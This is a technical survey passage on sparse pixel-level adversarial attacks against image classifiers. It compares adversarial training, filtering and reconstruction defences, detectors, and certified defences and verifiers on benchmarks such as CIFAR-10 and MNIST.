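Training against sparse attacks does not always lower accuracy on unaltered images by much. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 93.9% of these images correctly, compared with 89.8% for sTRADES and 84.5% for the sAT network trained for 20 pixels. On CIFAR-100, sTRADES lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 70.9%. The traffic-sign network's accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points, and on ImageNet-100 the sAT network was more accurate than the ordinary one, at 86.2% against 83.0%. That last comparison used only 500 images, so the difference amounts to 16 images.

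The additions that smooth the loss reduce accuracy on unaltered images more. When Zhong and colleagues added them to 20-step sTRADES on CIFAR-10, that accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.2%, while robust accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.5%.

### From robust accuracy to medians

The robust accuracies at different budgets give a rough median minimum count for each kind of training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Median minimum count in pixels, according to the attacks tried |
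|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 or fewer |
| L-infinity attacks, one network | 5 or fewer |
| L2 attacks, one network | 6 to 10 |
| L1 attacks, two networks | 10 or fewer |
| sAT | 11 to 15 |
| sTRADES, attacks on any pixels | more than 20 |
| sTRADES, patch attacks included | 18 or fewer |

The patch attacks show that changing 18 of an image's 1,024 pixels is enough to make sTRADES fail on at least half of the images, whereas the attacks on scattered pixels alone suggest that more than 20 are needed. The true median may be well below 18, since two patches are unlikely to be the best use of 18 pixels. The figure for sAT may also be too high, because the gradient was just as misleading on that network and Zhong and Liu did not report patch attacks on it for CIFAR-10.

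The L2-trained network gives more dependable evidence that training raises the number of pixels an attacker must change. Gradients guide attacks well on this network. Early in the search, changes proposed with the gradient succeeded almost 11 times as often as those of Sparse-RS. Under sAA with a budget of five pixels, the network stayed correct on 59.7% of images, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary network. Adding a variant of GRS lowered the 59.7% only to 57.8%. A new attack would have to remove nearly all of the difference between the networks to show that training had no effect on the number of pixels. Such an attack may exist, but the agreement between quite different methods makes it less likely here than on sTRADES.

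At larger budgets, the protection weakens on every network in these tests. With 30 pixels, about 3% of the image, sAA reduced robust accuracy to 0.7% on one L-infinity network, 0.0% on the L2 network and 19.5% on sAT. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 25 pixels is at most 26.7%, based on the single 5-by-5 patch. Zhong and Liu tested budgets of up to 50 pixels and report that, as the budget grows, both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS succeed on nearly every image.

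### What the results mean for the 2019 prediction

Adversarial training can raise the number of pixels an attacker must change without contradicting the predicted count of m + 1. For ten classes, the prediction is 11 coordinates, which can be spread over as many as 11 pixels. An ordinary network that fails after three changed pixels and an L2-trained network that fails after eight are therefore both compatible with it. The results are evidence against the broader claim that training has no effect, if "effect" includes how many valid changes an attacker needs.

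A network contradicts the predicted count only if it withstands every possible change to 11 coordinates. The two-patch attack on sTRADES could change up to 54 coordinates, and almost half of the images survived it. If a substantial share of these images also survive stronger attacks, they are exceptions to the prediction for valid pixel values. The attacks were untargeted, but an image that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one.

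The comparison is limited because the tests allowed only valid pixel values, whereas the 2019 argument allows any. The network also uses softplus, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so it is not piecewise linear and the conjecture does not strictly cover it.

The ImageNet-100 and traffic-sign networks avoid the second problem because they use ResNet-34, a standard design with ReLU units. Clipping the inputs would remove the first. On ImageNet-100, however, the sAT network misclassified 90% of images under a two-patch attack, including those it already got wrong, which leaves little evidence against a prediction of 101 coordinates. The traffic-sign network looks like a much clearer exception, because 85.4% of images were still classified correctly under attacks on 600 pixels, while the prediction for 43 kinds of sign is 44 coordinates. But sAA gave a similarly encouraging result on ImageNet-100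 before the patch attack fooled the network on most of the remaining images.

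## Whether filtering, reconstruction, randomness and detection help

Some defences leave the classifier's weights largely unchanged and instead smooth the input image, reconstruct it, add noise to it or reject it as suspicious. Shamir and colleagues named two of these, median filters and random noise, as possible exceptions to their conjecture.

Let p be the processing step and f the classifier. The defended system computes f(p(x)), so its robustness should be measured by how many pixels of x an attacker must change to make f(p(x)) wrong. Researchers have often used an easier measurement, in which they created adversarial examples for f alone, applied p to them and counted how many f then classified correctly. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows p and attacks the whole system.

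A processing step forces an attacker to change more pixels only if it limits how much any k changed pixels can affect the final answer. If it only undoes the changes that attacks on f usually make, an attacker who knows about the step can make different ones.

### Median filters and feature squeezing

A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels in the square centred on it, separately for each colour. A single white pixel on a black background disappears, because an attacker must whiten at least five of the nine pixels to turn the median white. If an attack needed 20 white pixels far apart, the attacker would have to change 100 pixels to get the same 20 through the filter.

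The squares overlap, however, so an attacker who knows about the filter can change fewer pixels by placing them side by side. Suppose the attacker whitens a 3-by-3 block, the pixel just above its middle column and the pixel just below it. Every square centred on a pixel of the block then contains at least five white pixels, so the whole block is white after filtering. This takes 11 changed pixels, compared with nine without the filter. A solid 5-by-5 patch loses only its four corners to the filter.

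In Zhong and Liu's tests, a single patch of this size fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image. That network had no median filter, but a filter that removes only the corners of a patch seems unlikely to help much. Filtering also erases any line one pixel wide, which lowers accuracy on small images. The enlarged digits discussed earlier avoided both problems because their blocks of identical pixels did not overlap and the medians lost no information.

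A median filter can also make a network look more robust than it is. Each filtered value equals one of nine inputs, and small changes to the other eight don't affect it, so gradients give the attacker little information. Attackers can get around this by running the real filter but calculating the gradient through a smoother substitute, a standard technique described in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Random searches such as Sparse-RS avoid the problem because they don't use gradients.

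Shamir and colleagues had hoped that filters would help because of their discontinuity. The median filter is continuous, but Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence that is discontinuous. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the scores jump. Their result doesn't show how many pixels an attacker must change, but it suggests that jumps can hide adversarial examples from gradient-based searches without removing them.

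Feature squeezing uses filters to detect adversarial examples. It runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified versions, for example one with a median filter and one with fewer colour levels, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colour levels should do little against sparse attacks, because many of them set pixels only to extreme values, such as black and white, which rounding leaves unchanged. Comparing the original with the median-filtered version should catch isolated pixels that the filter removes, but it is less likely to catch a solid patch, which remains after filtering.

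### Rebuilding the image from a few frequencies

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, designed a defence specifically for sparse attacks. It uses a cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For most natural images, a few of these patterns contain nearly all the information, which is what makes JPEG compression possible. A few altered pixels cannot be described by so few patterns, so an algorithm can try to separate them from the image.

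The algorithm alternates between estimating the original image and estimating the attacker's changes. It finds the k strongest wave patterns in the image, then assumes the attacker changed the t pixels that deviate most from them and subtracts those deviations. Suppose an image has five pixels, all 0.2, and an attacker sets one of them to 1. If the algorithm uses a single pattern, uniform brightness, it first estimates every pixel as the average, 0.36. The altered pixel deviates most, by 0.64. Subtracting this lowers the average to 0.232, and another round lowers it to 0.206. (The actual algorithm updates both estimates at once, but it approaches 0.2 in the same way.) The rebuilt image then goes to the classifier, which Bafna and colleagues trained on compressed images.

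For an image of n pixels, rebuilt from k patterns after an attacker alters t pixels, the error in the rebuilt patterns is provably at most of order √(kt/n) times the size of the part of the image that compression discards, however large the attacker's changes are. The theorem requires t to be small compared with n/k, and the constants in the proof make this very restrictive. For a two-dimensional cosine transform, n must be at least about 1,000 × k × t. With the 40 patterns used for MNIST, even one altered pixel requires an image of about 40,000 pixels, and an MNIST digit has 784. The theorem also covers only the rebuilt image, and a small remaining error could still change the classifier's answer.

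The experiments looked encouraging. They used two attacks, a saliency map attack that picks pixels by their influence on the scores, and an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The latter finds a change that fools the network, restores the pixels that matter least and repeats this with the remaining ones. The table shows the accuracy of the networks:

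| Images and attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, saliency map, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, saliency map, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, saliency map, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Both attacks targeted the classifier without the rebuilding step. In the Carlini–Wagner tests, the rebuilding algorithm also received the exact number of altered pixels in each image, which a real defender would not know.

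Bafna and colleagues thought it unclear how an attacker could design changes to survive the rebuilding, because they believed their defence was not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step was differentiable. They put the rebuilding algorithm in front of the classifier as an extra layer and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the combination. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels on MNIST, compared with about 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network.

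The two medians come from different networks, and both are upper bounds, since the attack finds a set of pixels that is "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". The comparison therefore can't exclude a small benefit, but it shows no sign of the large one that the original tests suggested. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the claim of more than 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels was implausible, because earlier research had found that changing 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to change how people label a digit.

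In the networks of Beliaev and colleagues, truncation limits how much a few altered pixels can affect each first-layer unit. Attacks on the complete network, including the truncation, still had to change more pixels than attacks on a network without it. The rebuilding algorithm would need a comparable limit on the effect of a few altered pixels at the size of real images, but its theorem doesn't provide one.

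For large photographs, Bafna and colleagues adapted the method to search for a single altered region. They tested it on circular stickers about 80 pixels wide, designed to make networks label images "toaster". The stickers lowered a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the defence raised it to 59.7%. These stickers, too, had not been designed to defeat the defence.

### Classifying by reconstruction

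*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) bases the classifier itself on reconstruction. Its method, analysis by synthesis, learns a separate model of the images in each class and classifies a digit by comparing how well each model fits it. An ordinary network can learn any pattern that separates a 7 from a 3, but this classifier chooses a wrong class only if that class's model fits the whole image better than the correct one does.

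A simplified version shows why this could force sparse attacks to change more pixels. Suppose each model produces the image in its class that is closest to the input, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest squared error. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one pixel can raise or lower each class's smallest error by at most 1, so it can narrow the gap between two classes by at most 2. If the closest image of a 7 has an error of 12 and the closest image from any other class has an error of 40, the gap is 28, and changing 13 pixels cannot alter the answer. The real model adds other terms to the error and has to search for its reconstructions, so this calculation only illustrates the idea.

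Schott and colleagues tested their model much more thoroughly than most defences of the time were tested. They used attacks with and without gradients, an attack designed for their model's structure, and the new Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible and which Beliaev and colleagues later used. They reported the best robustness on MNIST up to that point in L0, L2 and L-infinity distance. Most of the adversarial examples they found had moved far towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the two classes, as should happen with a robust classifier.

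Even so, a defender's own adaptive attacks are limited evidence that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The team broke all thirteen recent defences it examined, most of which had already passed such tests, by fitting existing techniques more closely to each defence.

One of the thirteen was another generative classifier, published by Li and colleagues in 2019. It combined three networks and four score terms, and standard attacks had failed against it even with unreasonably large changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone, with changes measured in L-infinity distance, reduced accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They left open whether similar attacks would work on the model of Schott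 and colleagues. That model's reported resistance to sparse attacks is therefore more credible than the Fourier defence's, but the evidence covers only handwritten digits and comes from the inventors' own tests.

### Random noise

The uncertainty that random noise creates should cost a sparse attacker few extra pixels, because each change can be much larger than the noise.

In the earlier example, a linear score uses 100 pixels, each able to lower the margin by 0.2, so an attacker needs 26 changes to overcome a margin of 5. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the effect of a single changed pixel, because the noise terms largely cancel. With 26 changes, the classifier now errs 84% of the time, and with 27 it errs 98% of the time, so the attacker needs only one extra pixel to succeed almost every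 time.

The noise may even help the attacker. With 24 changes, two fewer than needed without noise, the classifier errs 16% of the time. If the attacker can submit the same image ten times and the noise is new each time, the chance of at least one error is 82%. Tramèr and colleagues found this weakness in Li and colleagues' generative classifier, which uses random numbers internally. It misclassified some unaltered MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep resubmitting the same digit until the classifier erred.

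Randomness also makes gradients noisy, but an attacker can average them over many runs. Tramèr and colleagues did this to find changes that worked reliably despite the randomness. They also broke ME-Net, a defence that combines reconstruction with randomness.

Bafna and colleagues suggested starting their rebuilding algorithm from random values to stop attackers from reverse-engineering it. But their theorem implies that, where it applies, every starting point leads to nearly the same image, so a random start would leave the attacker with little uncertainty. A random step protects against sparse attacks only if it often removes the altered pixels. Randomised ablation does this by hiding most of the image, and it comes with a proof of robustness.

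### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

A detector doesn't have to classify an altered image correctly. It only has to recognise that something is wrong. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, proposed one that examines batches of inputs and compares them with a set of clean images. It uses the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer and measures two differences:

- how widely the features of the batch are spread
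- how much the features of each input vary when small random noise is added to it

To check whether the difference between the two groups of images is larger than chance would produce, the test mixes the groups and splits them at random many times. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the differences from random splits, so about 5% of clean batches cause a false alarm. The detection power is the share of adversarial batches that set off the alarm.

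The detector's power against Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10 was 1.000 or very close to it for budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. These tests used Sparse-PGD as an ordinary attack on the classifier, and Zhou and colleagues describe no version designed to evade the detector as well. The result therefore shows that Sparse-PGD leaves obvious traces when it isn't designed to avoid them.

Suppose 1,000 different changes to ten pixels would fool a classifier, and a detector recognises 990 of them. An attack that stops at the first success will usually pick one of the 990, so the measured detection rate is about 99%. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep looking for one of the other ten and evade it every time. Even ten pixels can be changed in an enormous number of ways, so a detector that misses a tiny share of them may still leave the attacker many to use.

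Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but only dense ones. With batches of ten adversarial inputs, an L-infinity attack that also tried to make the batch look normal reduced the power of the spread measure alone from 1.000 to 0.186. The combined detector's power fell only to 0.818, and it was 1.000 with batches of 30 or more. A different adaptive attack, which kept the L2 distance small, was more effective, and the combined detector caught only 44.8% of batches even when each held 50 inputs. A rival detector that judges each image separately caught none of the images from an attack adapted to it. We don't know how well USAD would perform against an adaptive sparse attack, and the large gap between the two dense results makes it hard to guess.

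The geometric argument suggests one way detectors can fail. The 2019 algorithm gives an altered image the same scores as an ordinary image from the target class, so a detector that uses only the scores cannot tell them apart. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues evaded a detector by matching an altered image's internal features to those of an ordinary image from another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time. Their attack changed every pixel slightly. By the geometric argument, changing 65 coordinates should be enough to match all the features in a network with 64 in its second-to-last layer, like the one Zhou and colleagues analysed, provided the argument's assumptions hold and values are unlimited. Matching the features would defeat USAD's measure of spread, but not necessarily its measure of how the features respond to noise.

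An attacker can also hide adversarial images among ordinary ones. The table shows USAD's detection power against a non-adaptive L-infinity attack when only some of the inputs in each batch were adversarial:

| Share of adversarial inputs | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor for streams of queries, not as a replacement for detectors that check single images. They note that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. When one image in a batch of 50 (2%) was adversarial, the alarm went off in 5% of batches, which is no higher than the false-alarm rate set for clean batches.

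## What can be proved about how many changes a network withstands

An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the network's answer for an image. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it proves that no change to a given number of pixels can alter the answer.

With ten classes (m = 10), a certificate at 11 pixels for a single correctly classified image would refute the claim that m + 1 valid changes always suffice, because it would rule out every wrong class under any valid change to 11 coordinates. Certificates at five pixels cannot refute the claim, however many there are.

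The certificate would have to be for an accurate network. To count against the 2019 conjecture, that network would also have to be a single piecewise linear one. Some of the largest certificates are instead for classifiers that decide by vote.

### Voting on mostly hidden images

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, designed a classifier whose label for an image can be proved to stay the same when up to a certain number of pixels are changed. It makes many copies of the image and hides all but h randomly chosen pixels in each. A network labels each copy, and the classifier returns the most common label. An attacker can influence only the copies in which at least one changed pixel is visible.

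Suppose the image has n pixels and the attacker changes r of them. There are C(n, h) ways to choose the visible pixels, and C(n − r, h) of these avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

D = 1 − C(n − r, h) ÷ C(n, h)

In the worst case, all of these copies voted for the correct class before the attack and vote for the same wrong class afterwards. The correct class then loses a share D of the votes. If it started with more than 1/2 + D of the votes, it keeps its majority, so the answer cannot change.

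For an MNIST digit, n is 784. With 45 visible pixels and 8 changed ones, D is about 0.38, so the correct class needs about 88% of the votes. With 11 changed pixels, it needs 98%. With 12, D exceeds one half and even a unanimous vote is not enough, so 11 changed pixels is the most that can be certified for any digit when 45 are visible. Showing fewer pixels raises this limit, which is roughly 0.69 × n/h, but makes the copies harder to recognise.

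The proof depends only on which pixels are visible, so it holds even if the changed pixels take values that no image can contain. Beliaev and colleagues report that ablation no longer protects the network when they allow such values. Both can be true because they compared defences by the number of pixels an attack needed to change, and this number can fall a lot without going below the number that the proof guarantees.

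The input must also show which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi encode each brightness value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce. A method from the same year, by Guang-He Lee and colleagues, replaced pixels with random values, so the input did not show which pixels were real. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation method.

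The table shows what Levine and Feizi's certificates cost in accuracy on unaltered images:

| Images | Visible pixels | Accuracy with ablation | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

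These medians cover all test images and count a misclassified image as a failure, which strongly affects the ImageNet results. Among the 61% of images classified correctly, the median certificate was 33 pixels. With only 500 visible pixels, the median over all images was 0 because barely more than half were classified correctly. Among the images with a certificate, it was 63. The ImageNet test used only 400 images.

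The certificates hold with only 95% confidence, because there are too many possible copies to label them all. Levine and Feizi labelled 1,000 random copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. One certificate takes about 11,000 runs of the network.

They also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack, using only 275 images because each step of the attack needed 10,000 runs. They counted an answer of "undecided" as a success for the attacker. The median adversarial example changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The true median for the minimum number of changed pixels is therefore probably between 8 and 31. The range is wide because the proof has to make the very pessimistic assumption that a single changed pixel among 45 visible ones always flips the vote, and because the attack may have missed smaller changes.

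### Certificates above 11 pixels

Some images have certificates well above these medians. Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) gives the relevant figures. Levine and Feizi wanted certificates against 5-by-5 patches and tried ordinary ablation for comparison. The ablation certificates don't depend on where the changed pixels are, so they hold for any 25 pixels.

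When each copy of an image showed only 25 of its 1,024 pixels, the CIFAR-10 classifier was correct on 68.3% of unaltered images. It had a certificate against changes to 25 pixels for 13.3% of all images, and each certificate required the correct label on about 96.5% of the image's copies. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of the images tested might be expected to receive a false certificate, which would still leave about 8% with a valid one.

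On MNIST, a classifier that was given five pixels per copy had certificates at 25 pixels for 7.6% of images, but it was correct on only 32.4% of unaltered digits. The CIFAR-10 result is more useful because it shows that a reasonably accurate ten-class classifier for photographs can withstand far more than 11 changes on some of them. For comparison, the network trained with sTRADES, which has no certificate, stays correct on at most 26.7% of images when an attacker may change 25 pixels.

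### Getting more from the same votes

The condition of 1/2 + D is stricter than necessary when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. For a digit with 45 visible pixels per copy and 5 changed pixels, D is about 0.26, so the condition requires about 76% of the votes. If the correct class has 70% and the next class has 10%, the worst possible attack leaves the correct class with 44% and the next class with at most 36%. The answer is therefore safe even though the condition fails.

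Levine and Feizi also prove this second certificate, but they use the first in their experiments. The second needs reliable estimates for all the classes at once, and the uncertainty grows with the number of classes. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues tightened the guarantees further in 2022. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, say the original guarantees are often loose, particularly when more pixels are changed, and treat the improved version as the best certified defence before their own.

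Their own method, feature partition aggregation, uses fixed groups of input coordinates instead of random copies. The groups do not overlap, and each has a separate submodel trained on it. The submodels vote. Changing one coordinate affects only one submodel, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two.

Suppose 60 submodels vote on a digit, with 45 votes for the class 7, 9 for the class 1 and the rest for other classes. After 17 changes, the 7 still has at least 28 votes and the 1 at most 26. With 18 changes, an attacker might force a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against changes to any 17 pixels, whatever values the attacker uses. The same guarantee holds if the attacker changes input values in the training data, because each submodel learns only from its own group of pixels. Ablation gives no guarantee against changes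 to the training data.

This certificate involves no random sampling and needs only one run of each submodel, so the example takes 60 runs instead of about 11,000. However, certifying 11 changed pixels requires at least 23 submodels, which leaves each one only about 34 pixels of a digit, or about 45 of a CIFAR-10 image. If each submodel used 45 pixels of a digit, there could be only 17 submodels, and they could certify at most 8 changed pixels, while ablation can certify 11 with 45 visible pixels. Ablation can in principle give stronger certificates from equally small pieces of the image, but it needs many more of them.

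### Boxes instead of votes

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* derives a classifier called Box-NN from its theory of separated classes. Box-NN describes each class by a set of boxes, and each box specifies a permitted range for every pixel. It classifies an image without voting, by counting how many pixels fall outside each box's ranges and picking the class of the box with the lowest count.

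Changing one pixel can raise or lower each count by at most one. Suppose a digit has 20 pixels outside the nearest box of its own class and 50 outside the nearest box of any other class. After 14 changes, the first count is at most 34 and the second is at least 36, so the classifier still gives the correct answer. As with the median, a pixel with an enormous value has no more effect than one just outside its range.

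One pass over the boxes gives both the prediction and the certificate. According to the paper, Box-NN does better than randomised ablation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Boxes may describe digits well, since digits are mostly black in the same places, but a horse can appear anywhere in a photograph and in many colours. This may be why Box-NN was hard to train on anything more complicated.

### Why these classifiers say little about the conjecture

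The 2019 conjecture covers neither voting classifiers nor Box-NN, because a voting classifier's scores jump whenever a vote changes and Box-NN's counts jump when a pixel leaves its range. Certificates for these classifiers therefore show that useful protection is possible, but they don't contradict the conjecture.

A small change would bring partition voting within its scope. Instead of casting a single vote, each submodel could give every class a score clipped to between 0 and 1, and the classifier could add up these scores. If the submodels are ReLU networks, the whole classifier is then a piecewise linear network. Changing a pixel still affects only one submodel, so it lowers the winning class's margin by at most 2. If that margin were greater than 22 on one digit, no 11 changes could alter the answer, even if the changed pixels could take any value.

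Like the median network, this one would be outside the 2019 algorithm's scope because clipping produces singular matrices. But its weights would be trained on real data, and its accuracy might be close to the voting version's.

### Bounds for ordinary networks

Proving the same thing about an ordinary network is much harder, because nothing in its design limits the influence of a pixel. A verifier has to show that no choice of pixels, with any combination of values they can take, changes the classification. An image of a digit has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels and about 1.6 × 10^24 sets of 11.

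A proof can avoid checking each set of pixels individually by calculating a range that must contain each unit's output, whichever pixels the attacker chooses. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) turned to such proofs in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* after breaking two defences against patches. One of those defences had classified 78% of ImageNet images correctly under 42-by-42-pixel patches, but this fell to 14% when they designed an attack that took the defence into account.

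For scattered changes, the verifier begins with the first layer. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing k pixels can move a unit's weighted sum by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring signs. Suppose a unit has a sum of 1.5 and weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Changing two pixels then keeps the sum between −0.1 and 3.1. The verifier passes these ranges through the remaining layers, and if the margin stays positive at the output, the image has a certificate.

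This is fast but often too pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose different pixels for each unit. Suppose two pixels are both 1 and the margin is

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 0.5

The margin is 1.5, and changing one pixel can lower it only to 0.5, so the network is safe. But either unit could fall to 0, so the ranges allow both to be 0 at once. That would give a margin of −0.5, so the proof fails.

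Chiang and colleagues deal with this partly by training the network to raise the calculated lower bound on the margin instead of the margin itself, which favours weights that make the bounds tight. They describe their results for scattered pixels as preliminary.

Linear bound propagation, a more precise method, keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. In the example, neither unit is ever negative for valid inputs, so the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5. Its lowest value after one change is 0.5, so the proof succeeds. When a unit may be active or inactive, the verifier replaces the bend in the ReLU with straight lines above and below it. This loses some precision, and the losses build up from layer to layer.

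### The shape of a sparse attack

Most such verifiers are designed for a convex set of permitted images, meaning one that contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. The set of images with at most k changed pixels is not convex. For example, when k is 1, one permitted image may differ from the original only in pixel A and another only in pixel B, but their average differs in both pixels and so is outside the set.

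In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted images. A greyscale pixel's share is the size of its change divided by the largest valid change in the same direction. For example, a pixel that falls from 0.7 to 0.3 has changed by 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, so its share is 57%. The set consists of all valid images whose pixel shares add up to at most k. For a colour pixel, the share is the largest of the shares for its three values.

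A linear function has the same minimum over this convex set as over the permitted images, so the verifier loses no precision for linear functions by using the convex set. The minimum is the original value minus the k largest effects, as in the formula for linear scores.

The limits on pixel values matter for this result. Without them, the condition on the shares would let an attacker put the whole budget into one pixel, and the bound would become k times the largest effect. Suppose one pixel can lower the score by 10.1 and 99 others can each lower it by 0.1. Five changes can then lower the score by at most 10.5, but the looser bound is 50.5. In high dimensions, the sets of changes allowed with and without the limits have almost the same volume, so volume is a poor guide to how useful a bound is.

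### Covering many pixel sets at once

Bounds over all possible choices of pixels soon become too loose, so verifiers divide the problem. Calzone (2023) and CoVerD (2024), two tools from Drachsler-Cohen's group, use covering designs, which are collections of pixel blocks chosen so that every possible set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. If a network keeps its answer however the pixels in a block change, it also keeps its answer when only some of those pixels change.

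For example, four pixels labelled 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs. The three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six, so three proofs can replace six. The savings are far greater for whole images. One block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five pixels. Covering every such set in an image of a digit still takes at least 1.15 million blocks of this size.

Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because it must cover changes to more pixels. When a proof fails, the tools divide the block into smaller ones. If the proof still fails for a block of k pixels, they use mixed-integer programming, an exact method that uses a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each ReLU unit is on or off. CoVerD improved on Calzone by mixing blocks of different sizes and estimating in advance which mixture would be fastest.

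An attacker limited to changing five pixels can change at most five of the pixels in a block of 50. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used their exact bound to add this limit to CoVerD, which made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work with a method that can also divide the problem by naming some of the changed pixels and leaving the rest open. For instance, it might try to prove that the network is safe when pixel 1 and any four others change. One such proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, the method names a second pixel and tries again, skipping every combination that an earlier proof already covers. Before it starts, it tests a sample of subproblems and chooses the way of dividing them with the shortest estimated running time.

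### How much verifiers can settle

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks, allowing three to six pixels to change, with 100 images each. Nine classified MNIST digits and two Fashion-MNIST pictures. At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The strongest earlier tool, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version of CoVerD, verified 42.5% and 61.4% respectively.

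A candidate is a correctly classified image with no known adversarial example within the budget. The percentages therefore measure the verifier's performance rather than the networks' robustness. Of the 1,100 cases at five pixels, the networks misclassified 42 before any pixels were changed, and attacks or earlier verification runs had found adversarial examples for another 318. FocusBranch verified 641 of the remaining 740.

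Counting all 1,100 cases puts limits on both sides of the true robust accuracy:

| Pixels changed | Proved robust | No adversarial example known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 6 | 33.4% | 58.7% |

The two columns agree at three pixels, so the robust accuracy is known exactly and no future attack can lower it. At five pixels, a better attack could lower it by at most nine percentage points. The median minimum number of changed pixels over these cases is at least six.

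The networks are very small, with between 384 and 4,504 units. Deng and colleagues also tried a digit network with 34,688 units, but only for three-pixel changes and on ten images. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates on that network, taking about 13 minutes for each success. On the only CIFAR-10 network, it verified four of five candidates, also for three-pixel changes. ImageNet networks cannot yet be verified in this way.

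Even for the small networks, checking whether the network withstands five changed pixels in an image took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on a server with four powerful graphics cards. These averages exclude the cases that FocusBranch did not finish within 30 minutes.

Much of the progress on convolutional networks comes from using the hardware better. Deng and colleagues repeated the tests, mostly at five and six pixels, with parallel computation switched off in both tools. FocusBranch then verified 292 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the older tool, but on convolutional networks it verified 140, compared with 155.

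The tests also include a 1,000-unit network and a version of it with additional training against sparse attacks. The additional training made robustness easier to prove without making the network noticeably harder to attack. At five pixels, known attacks broke about as many images on each network, leaving 68 candidates for the original and 70 for the retrained one. But FocusBranch verified 47 cases on the original and 61 on the retrained network. At six pixels, it verified 13 and 29.

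A certificate can also be wrong because of a fault in the program that produces it. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a software library for calculating such bounds, certified some images for which they already had adversarial examples. Its mathematics was sound, but the program assumed that all inputs lay between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used a different scale.

### The gap between 6 and 11 pixels

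FocusBranch's largest budget is six pixels, so its results do not test the prediction of 11 changes for ten classes. A digit image has about five billion times as many sets of 11 pixels as sets of six. Better bounds could let a verifier settle many of these sets together, but the share of candidates that FocusBranch verified already fell from 86.6% at five pixels to 56.8% at six.

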